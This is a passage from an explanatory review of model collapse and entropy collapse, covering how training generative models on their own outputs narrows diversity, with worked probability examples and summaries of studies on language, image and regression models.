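# Diversity loss and entropy collapse in models trained on their own outputs

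## What does it mean for a model's outputs to narrow, and how is it measured?

A generative model learns from examples and produces new ones, such as text, images or computer code. Some of its training examples may themselves be generated by models, either because generated text has entered the data that developers collect or because developers deliberately train a model on its own better answers. Models trained this way tend to lose variety. Common outputs become more common, rare ones disappear, and in bad cases quality falls too. *Model collapse* usually means the loss of rare outputs, and later of quality, over successive generations of models trained on generated data, though definitions vary. *Entropy collapse* means that the spread of a model's probabilities becomes very low during reinforcement learning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-training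 for mathematical reasoning, notes that researchers often treat narrower behaviour, narrower token probabilities and fewer distinct solutions as equivalent, although measurements of them can disagree.

### Outputs as a probability distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible string of text. It works piece by piece: given the text so far, it puts a probability on each possible next token (a word or part of a word), including a marker that ends the string. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps, as *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) sets out:

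$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To generate an answer, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The model is called a *policy* when it is viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Its most probable output is the *mode*, and its rare outputs make up the *tail*. The *base model* is the model before the training stage under discussion, usually one trained only to predict text.

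As a running example, suppose a model answers a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A and B are correct and reach the same result by different strategies, such as a geometric proof and an algebraic one, while C is wrong. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, but here we treat each answer as a single unit.

A setting called *temperature* (T) changes the probabilities before each draw. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines it as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stay the same at T = 1, become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. Low temperature improves the quality of text but reduces its diversity, a trade-off that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) described.

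In practice, software applies temperature to each token rather than to the whole answer, which can give different results. Suppose 60% of answers start with one opening, which then splits evenly into three endings, while the other 40% share a second opening and a single ending. At a temperature near zero, token-by-token sampling picks the first opening and produces an answer with a probability of 20%, although the most probable answer has a probability of 40%. Applying temperature to whole answers would avoid this, but doing so exactly is intractable.

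A low temperature narrows outputs only while the setting is in use, whereas training changes the probabilities themselves. If a round of training moves the example to 0.97 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.01 for C, raising the temperature to 3 gives 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. This makes the useful alternative, B, more likely, but also the wrong one, C. B was three times as likely as C before training and is now only slightly more likely.

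### The training methods

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers give the model finished answers and adjust its parameters to make each token in them more probable. Every example counts equally, and whoever supplies the answers determines what the model learns.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) needs only questions whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. The model makes attempts, the program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It draws a group of answers to one question and turns each reward *r* into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better that answer scored than its group:

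$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Ten draws from the example might give six A, three B and one C. If A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, and C is wrong and earns 0, the mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Each A and B then gets an advantage of +0.33, and the C gets −3. The update weights every token of an answer by that answer's advantage. If all ten answers had been correct, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question in its training run.

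Two devices restrain the updates. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability far beyond its previous value in one step. The original algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, measured by the *KL divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is computed. Let *p* be the original example and *q* the narrowed version with 0.97 on A. KL(p‖q) is 0.75, mostly because *q* rarely produces B, which *p* often produces. KL(q‖p) is only 0.39, since it averages over what *q* produces, which is almost always A. Some recent work, including *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), drops the KL penalty altogether.

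Many qualities have no automatic check, and there developers fall back on comparisons: a person, or another model, picks the better of two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs directly, without first building a separate model of the reward. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, their method (DPO) minimizes

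$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref a frozen reference copy, σ the logistic function, and β a number that sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. Each update raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one, and it does so most forcefully for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The pairs often come from the model itself. If the labeller likes geometric proofs, DPO will push A up and B down although both are correct, which a checker of correctness would not do.

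*Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. In the on-policy variant, the student writes an answer and the teacher assigns probabilities at every token, so the student gets feedback throughout the answer rather than one score at the end. Developers must choose the direction of the KL divergence. KL(teacher‖student) heavily penalizes the student for omitting anything the teacher would produce, while under KL(student‖teacher) the student can settle on one of the teacher's modes with little penalty. In *self-distillation*, the teacher and student are the same network, or close copies, but the teacher's prompt also contains something the student's lacks, such as a worked solution or an error message from a failed run.

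### Three loops

A model can learn from its own outputs through any of these methods, but they differ in how they reinforce some outputs and not others. Most of the later evidence depends on this difference.

In *recursive training*, text from one model enters the training set of the next, through a web crawl or by design. In the simplest case, nobody grades the text, and the next model learns from a finite sample drawn by chance. Robert and Qader therefore trace model collapse to finite sampling rather than to the training objective.

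In reinforcement learning, a score rather than chance determines which of the model's outputs become more likely. The score may come from an automatic checker, a learned reward model or a person's choice between two answers. DPO belongs in this category when the model generates its own answer pairs. Those pairs usually come from a fixed earlier copy of the model, whereas GRPO samples new answers from the model as it changes during training.

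The remaining loop is *self-imitation*, in which the model learns to reproduce an improved version of its own answers. One way to improve them is to filter. Developers sample many answers, discard the wrong ones and run supervised fine-tuning on the rest. In the example, this removes C and leaves A at two thirds and B at one third. Filtering is closely related to reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeekMath* writes both as one formula whose three parts are where the answers come from, what scores them and the weight each receives. Filtering gives correct answers a weight of one and wrong answers a weight of zero, while GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely.

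Self-distillation instead improves a model's answers by adding a solution to its prompt. The model with the solution acts as the teacher, and its probabilities determine which attempts are favored. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, contrast this with a checker, which rewards all correct answers equally. A teacher with a geometric proof in its prompt gives higher probability to attempts that resemble that proof, so a correct algebraic attempt gets weaker support.

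### Entropy

The most common measure of spread is *entropy*, the average of minus the log probability of what the model outputs:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The example has an entropy of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats. The narrowed version, with a probability of 0.97 on A, has an entropy of 0.15 nats. Three equally likely answers would have an entropy of 1.10 nats, and a single certain answer would have an entropy of zero.

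Researchers cannot sum over all possible texts, so they compute entropy over the next token and average it across the tokens of many sampled answers. Hao and colleagues define policy entropy this way. This measure takes little compute, and developers can follow it at every step of training.

Entropy can fall without the model losing anything useful. In the example, filtering out the incorrect strategy C lowers entropy from 0.90 to 0.64 nats and removes only errors. But a model that puts two thirds of its probability on A, none on B and one third on C also has an entropy of 0.64 nats, even though it has lost a correct strategy and is wrong a third of the time.

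Varied wording can also raise entropy when the strategy never changes. A model that always uses strategy A but phrases it in ten equally likely ways has an entropy of 2.30 nats, far more than the example with two strategies. Averaging over tokens can hide variation in strategy. If the choice of strategy happens at one token of a thousand-token answer and the rest is fixed, those 0.90 nats become an average of 0.0009 per token. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found real models, answering science questions, that had higher token entropy but lower useful diversity.

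### pass@k

A more practical test is whether extra attempts help. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark score averages this over its problems. The share of problems that a model solves at least once within a large number of attempts is its *coverage*. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed how much repetition can matter. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with a hundred.

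Since *p* is unknown, they drew *n* answers per problem (200 in their case), counted the *c* correct ones and computed

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups of *k* answers, picked from the *n*, that contain no correct one. Substituting *c/n* for *p* in the first formula is simpler but gives a biased estimate. For a problem with *p* = 0.5 and only two samples, the true pass@2 is 0.75. The estimator of Chen and colleagues returns 0 when both samples fail, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1 otherwise, so it averages 0.75. Substituting *c/n* gives an average of 0.625.

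Nicolicioiu and colleagues use the slope of the pass@k curve to measure *functional diversity*. A flat curve means that further attempts solve nothing new. But pass@k does not count strategies. On the question in the example, training that moves the probabilities to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 raises pass@1 from 0.90 to 0.99 and improves pass@k at every *k*. The lost diversity lowers pass@k only on some other question where A fails and B works. If the model spreads its attempts there in the same proportions, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls from 97% before the training to 18% after it.

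Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) examined a set of probability exercises whose answers took only 30 different values. A hundred uniform guesses among 30 values would include the right one 97% of the time, without any reasoning. Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time and another solves half the problems every time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but as τ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the first model's Cover@τ falls from 1 to 0 while the second's stays at 0.5. Researchers dispute how far such luck explains the cases in which base models overtake their trained successors at large *k*.

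Scores also depend on temperature. The best setting for one mid-sized Codex model was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that a model solves different problems at different temperatures, and that spreading attempts over several temperatures added 7.3 points on average over using one. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that this advantage is typically modest when the single temperature suits the number of attempts, so part of the 7.3-point gain may reflect a poorly chosen baseline. Comparing two models at the same temperature can favour the one it suits better. Small benchmarks also make scores noisier. The AIME mathematics competition has thirty questions, and Robert and Qader cite a spread of up to fifteen points between two random seeds.

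### Semantic diversity and calibration

*Semantic diversity* is the number of different strategies in a set of answers. Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a task in which they could count strategies exactly. The model must find a path through a graph whose branches consist of birds, fruits or other categories, and they count how many categories appear in 64 attempts. Proofs and essays have no such labels, so someone has to decide when two answers use the same approach, and the measured diversity depends on that decision.

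The count also depends on the number of draws. Four draws from the original example contain 1.73 correct strategies on average, and four from the narrowed version contain 1.08. With 64 draws, the narrowed version also reaches 1.73, because even a strategy with probability 0.02 will probably appear at least once, and the count doesn't measure how often it appears.

*Calibration* concerns the match between confidence and success. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence *c*, a share *c* is correct:

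$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

To summarize calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. In the example, A and B lead to the same result, so the model's confidence in that result is 0.9. If results with 0.9 confidence are right nine times in ten, the model is calibrated. If training raises its confidence to 0.99 across many such questions but the results are still right nine times in ten, the model is overconfident by nine percentage points. Confidence can mean the probability of an answer, the agreement among repeated samples, or a percentage written in the text, and a model may be calibrated in one of these senses but not another. Even a well-calibrated model's confidence may not be useful. A model that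 is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

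## Why do rare outputs disappear when a model learns only from its predecessor's samples?

Suppose an output has probability 0.01 under one model, and the next model trains on 100 of that model's samples. The probability that the output never appears in those samples is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A learner that estimates probabilities by counting then assigns it a probability of zero, so it can't appear in any later model's samples. About 26% of the time, the output appears at least twice, and its estimated probability rises to at least 0.02. Gains and losses balance on average, but an output that gains probability in one generation can still disappear permanently in a later one.

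Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write this as a chain. If $P_k$ is the output's probability in generation *k*, and every generation trains on *n* samples, then

$$nP_{k+1} \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, P_k)$$

An output's probability stops changing only when it reaches 0 or 1. Since its average across runs stays the same, an output that starts at 0.01 ends at 1 in 1% of runs and at 0 in the other 99%. In the running example, where A, B and C start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a long enough chain ends with only A in 60% of runs, only B in 30%, and only the wrong answer C in 10%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the surviving output is in effect a single random draw from the original distribution. The mode is therefore the most likely to survive because it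 starts with the highest probability, not because sampling loss inherently favors the mode or correct answers.

Variety falls at a predictable rate, which can be measured by the probability that two draws differ. In the example, this probability starts at 0.54. Each draw from the new model repeats one of the *n* samples it learned from. Two draws repeat the same sample with probability 1/*n*, in which case they must agree. Otherwise, they differ as often as two draws from the old model did. The expected probability of a difference is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* each generation. With *n* = 100, it falls from 0.54 to about 0.20 in 100 generations.

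Gene variants disappear from small populations in the same way. The gene copies in one generation are a random sample of the copies in the generation before, so a rare variant can vanish even if it does its carriers no harm. Biologists call this genetic drift, and it works faster in smaller populations. Mutation and migration bring new variants into a population, but a counting learner that trains only on its predecessor's samples has no source of new outputs. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proved that pure resampling ends in a single random point for very general kinds of data, and that any steady inflow of outside data prevents this, though the samples remain noisier than fresh ones.

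### The Gaussian case

A model that fits a smooth curve can produce values that were missing from its data, which a counting learner cannot do, but it still loses spread. The simplest case is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Each generation draws *n* values from its predecessor's curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean $\bar{x}$:

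$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 - (\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

The first term on the right averages σ². The second averages σ²/*n*, because that is the variance of a mean of *n* values. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

The sample mean lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does, so distances from it understate the spread. With *n* = 100, the variance is expected to shrink by 1% per generation, which leaves about 37% of it after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

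The mean also shifts at each generation. Each fitted mean differs from the previous one by a random error whose variance is the previous curve's variance divided by *n*, so the errors get smaller as the curve narrows. Over the whole chain, the expected variances of these errors add up to exactly the original variance, σ². The curve therefore shrinks to a point that typically lies about one original standard deviation from the starting mean. This matches the counting case, where the chain also ends on something like one draw from the original distribution.

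Statisticians can correct the underestimate by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The expected variance then stays at σ², but the variance still goes to zero in almost every run because the estimation errors multiply across generations. If each generation multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, the average factor would be 1, but one increase and one decrease together would multiply the variance by 0.75. After 100 generations with fifty of each, less than a millionth of the variance would be left. The average over all runs stays at its starting value only because a few runs, with far more increases than decreases, reach enormous values.

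For the Gaussian, the logarithm of the random factor averages about −1/*n*. Logarithms add up over generations, so the typical variance after *k* generations is about $e^{-k/n}$ of the original, the same rate at which the uncorrected estimator shrinks the average variance. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 such chains with a known mean, a starting variance of 1 and 100 samples per generation. After 100 generations, the variance was at or below 0.05 in about 10% of the chains. After 500 generations, that share was over 70%, but the largest variance in any chain exceeded 10,000.

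This explains how, in the Gaussian theorem of Shumailov and colleagues, the variance can go to zero with probability one while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Rare runs dominate the expectation. Xu and colleagues consider the typical run more informative for large language models, because a developer goes through one chain of models, not an average of thousands.

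### How many generations the loss takes

A limit of zero says little about what happens in five or ten generations. For the counting learner, Suresh and colleagues proved that a word which occurred λ times in the original data is still in use after *k* generations with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$$

A word that occurred 100 times thus has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations. For a word that occurred once, a sharper version of the bound gives 63% after one generation and about 16% after ten. The time to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to its original count. The bounds matched well with results from simple models that predict each word from the few words before it, trained on Wikipedia text with a million tokens generated per round.

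Their Gaussian result bounds the probability that the standard deviation is still above some small value ε:

$$\Pr(\sigma_k > \epsilon) \le \frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\, e^{-k/(4n-1)}$$

With 100 samples per generation, this bound guarantees that the standard deviation is below a tenth of its starting value in 95% of chains after about 2,100 generations. With 1,000 samples, the same guarantee requires about 21,000 generations. The real decline is faster than the bound implies, but the time needed still grows with the sample size *n*.

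Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time when models estimate well and train on many samples. That holds for common words, but many of the distinct words in an ordinary collection of text occur only once or twice, and these begin to disappear in the first generation. Even so, sampling loss alone would hardly damage a large language model's general competence within ten generations, yet experiments have found such damage.

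### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues, whose work first circulated as a preprint in 2023, named the effect *model collapse* and attributed it to three errors that compound over generations. *Statistical approximation error* is the sampling loss described above, and it would disappear with unlimited data. *Functional expressivity error* arises when a model cannot represent its data, for instance when a single Gaussian is fitted to a mixture of two. *Functional approximation error* comes from the training procedure, for example from biases in the optimization method. These errors can add outputs as well as remove them. An overfitted model may put high probability on a region where it had no data, and its successor then trains on samples from that region as though they were real. The tails disappear in *early* collapse, and by *late* collapse the model has converged to a distribution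 that hardly resembles the original, often with much less variance.

They tested this on OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text cut into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue every block with 64 more tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations, with five random seeds. They measured *perplexity* on real test text, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

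OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real text. Training on generated text alone, with five passes through the data per generation, raised its perplexity by 20 to 28 points. A second setup used ten passes and mixed in a random 10% of the original text at every generation, and there the degradation was minor. The two setups also differ in the number of passes, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of real text alone.

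Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, which is the expected narrowing, but also a growing number of passages that the original model would almost never generate. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Errors like this had replaced the rare text found in the original data. Because much of the output was repetitive, Shumailov and colleagues also ran the experiment with a penalty for repetition. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, so repetition does not explain the collapse.

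The models in this experiment generated text by five-way beam search rather than random sampling, so it is less clear how far the experiment bears on sampling loss. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. In the running example, it would return A every time, and B and C would disappear after one generation however many answers the model wrote. The prompts came from real text throughout, which kept some variety in the data, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of sampling error from that of a decoding rule that strongly favours the mode.

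A low temperature has a similar but milder effect. Suppose each generation samples whole answers at a temperature of 0.8 and the next generation learns the resulting probabilities perfectly. Over ten generations, this raises the original probabilities to the power 1.25^10, or about 9.3, before rescaling. A ends up with 99.8%, B with 0.2% and C with almost nothing, even with unlimited samples. I.i.d. sampling at temperature 1 would leave the expected probabilities unchanged.

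### What language models lose first

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tracked particular features of language through ten generations of larger models, using LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are openly available and have about seven billion parameters each. In every generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages from short prompts, and the next model trained on them. Each new model started from the same original base rather than the previous fine-tuned version, so any damage could pass between generations only through the text. They ran every condition with five random seeds.

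Features that were rare to begin with declined most. Guo and colleagues sorted 50 grammatical constructions by frequency and measured the entropy within each quarter of the list. In LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original entropy by generation ten, compared with 88% for the most frequent quarter. Constructions whose use depends on context, such as rhetorical questions or "it was John who left", lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 6.1 for passives, comparatives and similar forms and 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Plain transitive sentences persisted throughout.

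Irregular verb forms declined by 42.7% in English. By generation three, "wrung" had become "wringed", while the far more common "went" still appeared in 94% of the contexts that called for it at generation ten. The share of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, from 0.48 to 0.70 in German and from 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish.

Sampling loss can explain why "wrung" disappears from the training text, but not why the model then writes "wringed". To explain that, Guo and colleagues draw on research on *iterated learning*, which studies how a language changes as each learner picks it up from the one before. Learners fill gaps in what they hear according to their own biases, so over many generations the language drifts towards what is easy to learn. In a language model, the base model's existing tendencies act as these biases. The simple counting argument also needs qualifying, because pretraining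 had already exposed the model to "wrung" and it could still produce the word, but fine-tuning on text with fewer and fewer irregular forms made it increasingly unlikely to do so.

Their strongest evidence for this account is a measure of how closely similarity in sentence form tracks similarity in meaning. It rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, whereas under a simple account of collapse it would only fall. The early rise might just reflect the removal of noise from human text, so they repeated the experiment with artificially regular text. The measure again rose and then fell, but it rose only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak evidence against the noise explanation.

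Some of their other results do less to distinguish between explanations. How long a construction lasted correlated at 0.73 with the logarithm of its frequency, but ordinary sampling loss would also remove rare constructions first. They also report that the exponent relating a word's frequency to its rank fell from 1.07 to 0.82, and interpret this as narrowing. But a smaller exponent by itself means that frequency is spread more evenly over the ranked words.

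Generation settings can also remove rare outputs. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together cover 95% of the probability. A token in the remaining 5% never appears, however many passages the model writes. In their tests, both the temperature and the number of passages affected how quickly the language changed. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 moved the peak of the form-and-meaning measure from generation four to generation two, and cutting the number of passages to 5,000 moved it to generation one or two.

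### From new images to copies

Image generators show similar losses. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), Alemohammad and colleagues trained them in loops on their own output, with and without real images mixed in. Without enough fresh real images, either the quality or the diversity of the output fell over the generations. They called this decline "model autophagy disorder".

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, found that diffusion models, which make images by removing random noise step by step, can shift over generations from making new images to copying their training images. Using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, they trained a new model from scratch in each generation, only on the previous model's images. They measured novelty by the distance from each generated image to the nearest image in the model's training set.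 With 32,768 images per generation, the early models made new images and the later ones only copied. With 1,024, the model was already copying in the first generation. The average distance fell almost exponentially, more slowly for larger training sets.

The training set stayed the same size within each chain, so a shortage of images cannot explain the change. Shi and colleagues found that the generated images had formed many tight clusters, although their overall range remained fairly stable. Variance mainly reflects that range and can miss such clustering, whereas entropy falls as neighbouring images move closer together. Across all dataset sizes and generations, the training set's entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the study's novelty measure, and its variance had a much weaker one.

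They conclude that falling entropy directly drives the shift to copying, but a correlation can't establish that. Part of the correlation may also come from how they measured the two quantities. They estimated entropy from the distance between each training image and its nearest neighbour in the training set, and novelty from the distance between each generated image and its nearest neighbour in the same set. Both measures can fall if the training images bunch together.

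Copying also removes the protection that a large dataset gives against sampling loss. Suresh and colleagues' slow rates of loss apply to outputs that occur many times in the data, but each image in a set of distinct images occurs only once. If a model only reproduces training images at random, and generates as many as it trained on, the next training set lacks about 37% of the originals. After ten generations, about 16% of the originals are left, whether the set began with a thousand images or a billion.

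## Does keeping real data in the training set prevent the loss?

In most of the chains described so far, each model's output replaced its predecessor's training data. Language model developers tend to add to their data instead. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and the added data presumably included both human and generated text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared *replacement* with *accumulation*, in which each generation's output is added to all the earlier data, including the original real data.

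Suppose the counting learner starts with 100 real answers to the question in the running example, adds 100 generated answers per generation and always learns from the whole pool. At generation *i*, the new batch is only 1/*i* of the pool, so chance errors in the batch move the estimated probabilities only 1/*i* as far as they would under replacement. The expected probability that two draws differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/(100*i*²) each generation, rather than by 1 − 1/100. It starts at 0.54 and stays at about 0.53 however long the chain runs, whereas replacement reduces it to 0.20 in 100 generations. Every output in the original sample also stays in the pool, although its share may become small. Accumulation can't recover an output that the original sample missed.

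### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression. Each example pairs an input *x*, which is a list of *d* numbers, with a label *y*, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights by least squares from *T* real examples. It then generates new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model is fitted to those labels. The test error is the expected squared difference between the fitted model's predictions and the predictions made with the true weights.

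If a model learned from the newest batch alone, it would recover the weights that generated the batch plus a random error $e_n$. Under replacement, this is all that happens, so the errors pile up:

$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n$$

Under accumulation, all batches share the same inputs, so fitting the pool amounts to averaging the fits to the separate batches. The *n* − 1 older batches average to the previous estimate, and the new one gives the previous estimate plus its error:

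$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + (\hat w_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

Dividing an error by *n* divides its square by *n*². Since the errors are independent, their expected squares add up, and the test errors after *n* generations are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = V n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = V\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < V\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}, \qquad V = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

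The sum has a limit because its terms shrink fast enough. From *i* = 2 onwards, 1/*i*² is less than 1/(*i* − 1) − 1/*i*. Adding these differences cancels everything except the first and last fractions, which leaves less than 1. The first term of the sum is 1, so the whole sum stays below 2. Its limit is π²/6, or about 1.645. With *T* = 100, *d* = 10 and σ² = 1, the error of the first model is 0.11. After 100 generations it is 11.2 under replacement and 0.18 under accumulation.

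A larger training set alone does not keep the error bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a chain in which generation *i* trains on *iT* examples, all from the latest model. Each generation then adds error with a variance of about *V*/*i* instead of *V*/*i*². The total variance grows without limit, although slowly, and is about 5.2*V* after 100 generations.

Accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but in this example the added synthetic data brings no improvement. By generation 100, the pool holds 10,000 examples, of which 1% are real, and the model's error is 64% higher than that of the first model, which was trained on 100 real examples. A model trained on 10,000 real examples would have an error of about 0.001, roughly 180 times lower than the generation-100 model's.

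### Tests on stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data came from models. In each generation, the latest model wrote a new set of the same size. The table gives the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out original stories.

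| Model and sampling temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulating | Generation 4, replacing | Generation 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Ten generations of replacing the training data with model output raised the small GPT-2 model's perplexity from about 6 to 18 at a sampling temperature of 1, and to about 19,000 at 0.3. When the replacement set grew to match the accumulated set in size, the loss at generation four was 2.18, better than with ordinary replacement but still worse than at the start.

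Under accumulation, the loss fell slightly, which the regression result does not predict. Each model in the main runs made a single pass over its data, so a larger pool also meant more training updates. These small models may have benefited from the longer training.

Results for other kinds of data were less uniform. With a diffusion model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, the loss stayed roughly level over eight generations of accumulation. With variational autoencoders, which compress images into short codes and generate new images from random codes, the loss kept rising, though far more slowly than under replacement. When trained on photographs of faces, the autoencoders under replacement ended up producing essentially one face. Under accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared. The same models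 could reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so they could still represent this rare feature but seldom generated it. A modest rise in average error could easily hide this kind of diversity loss.

### Strong model collapse

Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as its size or training data grows. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analysed collapse as a change in these laws. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) later showed that mixing in real data may not restore the original laws.

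They also study linear regression, but for a single round of training on a mixture. A share *s* of the *n* training examples is synthetic, meaning that its labels come from the wrong weights. The number *c*² measures how far predictions from the wrong weights are from the true ones. When there are many more examples than weights, the test error is approximately

$$E \approx \sigma^2\frac{d}{n} + s^2c^2$$

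The first term is sampling error, which vanishes as the training set grows. The second does not depend on *n*. The fitted weights end up a fraction *s* of the way from the true weights to the wrong ones, and squaring that gap gives *s*²*c*². Adding more data of the same mixture reduces the sampling error but does not close the gap.

Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1% in its literature survey. The formula puts a floor under the error for any constant synthetic share above zero, so neither number is a threshold. If *c*² and σ² are both 1, a 1% share creates a floor of 0.0001, and ordinary sampling error is larger than that until the training set has 10,000 examples per weight. With a 10% share, the floor is 0.01, and sampling error falls to that level at 100 examples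 per weight.

Giving real examples more weight does not solve the problem. Dohmatob and colleagues derived the best weighting and found that it approaches ignoring the synthetic examples entirely as the data grows relative to the number of parameters. In their theory, larger models amplify the harm from poor synthetic data, although this effect can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

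Dohmatob and colleagues' language-model evidence is weaker than their theorem. They trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of short children's stories, some of them written by another GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. When a moderate share of the stories was synthetic, the models improved more slowly with additional tokens. Dohmatob and colleagues expect the improvement to level off eventually, but the runs did not establish that it does. The performance of small image-recognition networks did level off when some of their labels came from another network with added noise.

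The two regression results are compatible. Accumulation keeps the error below a fixed bound, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether the error keeps falling as the amount of data grows. Most of the accumulated pool carries the chance errors of the first small sample, just as the synthetic share in the formula carries the wrong weights. In both cases, the inherited error remains however much data there is.

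### When collapse both occurs and does not

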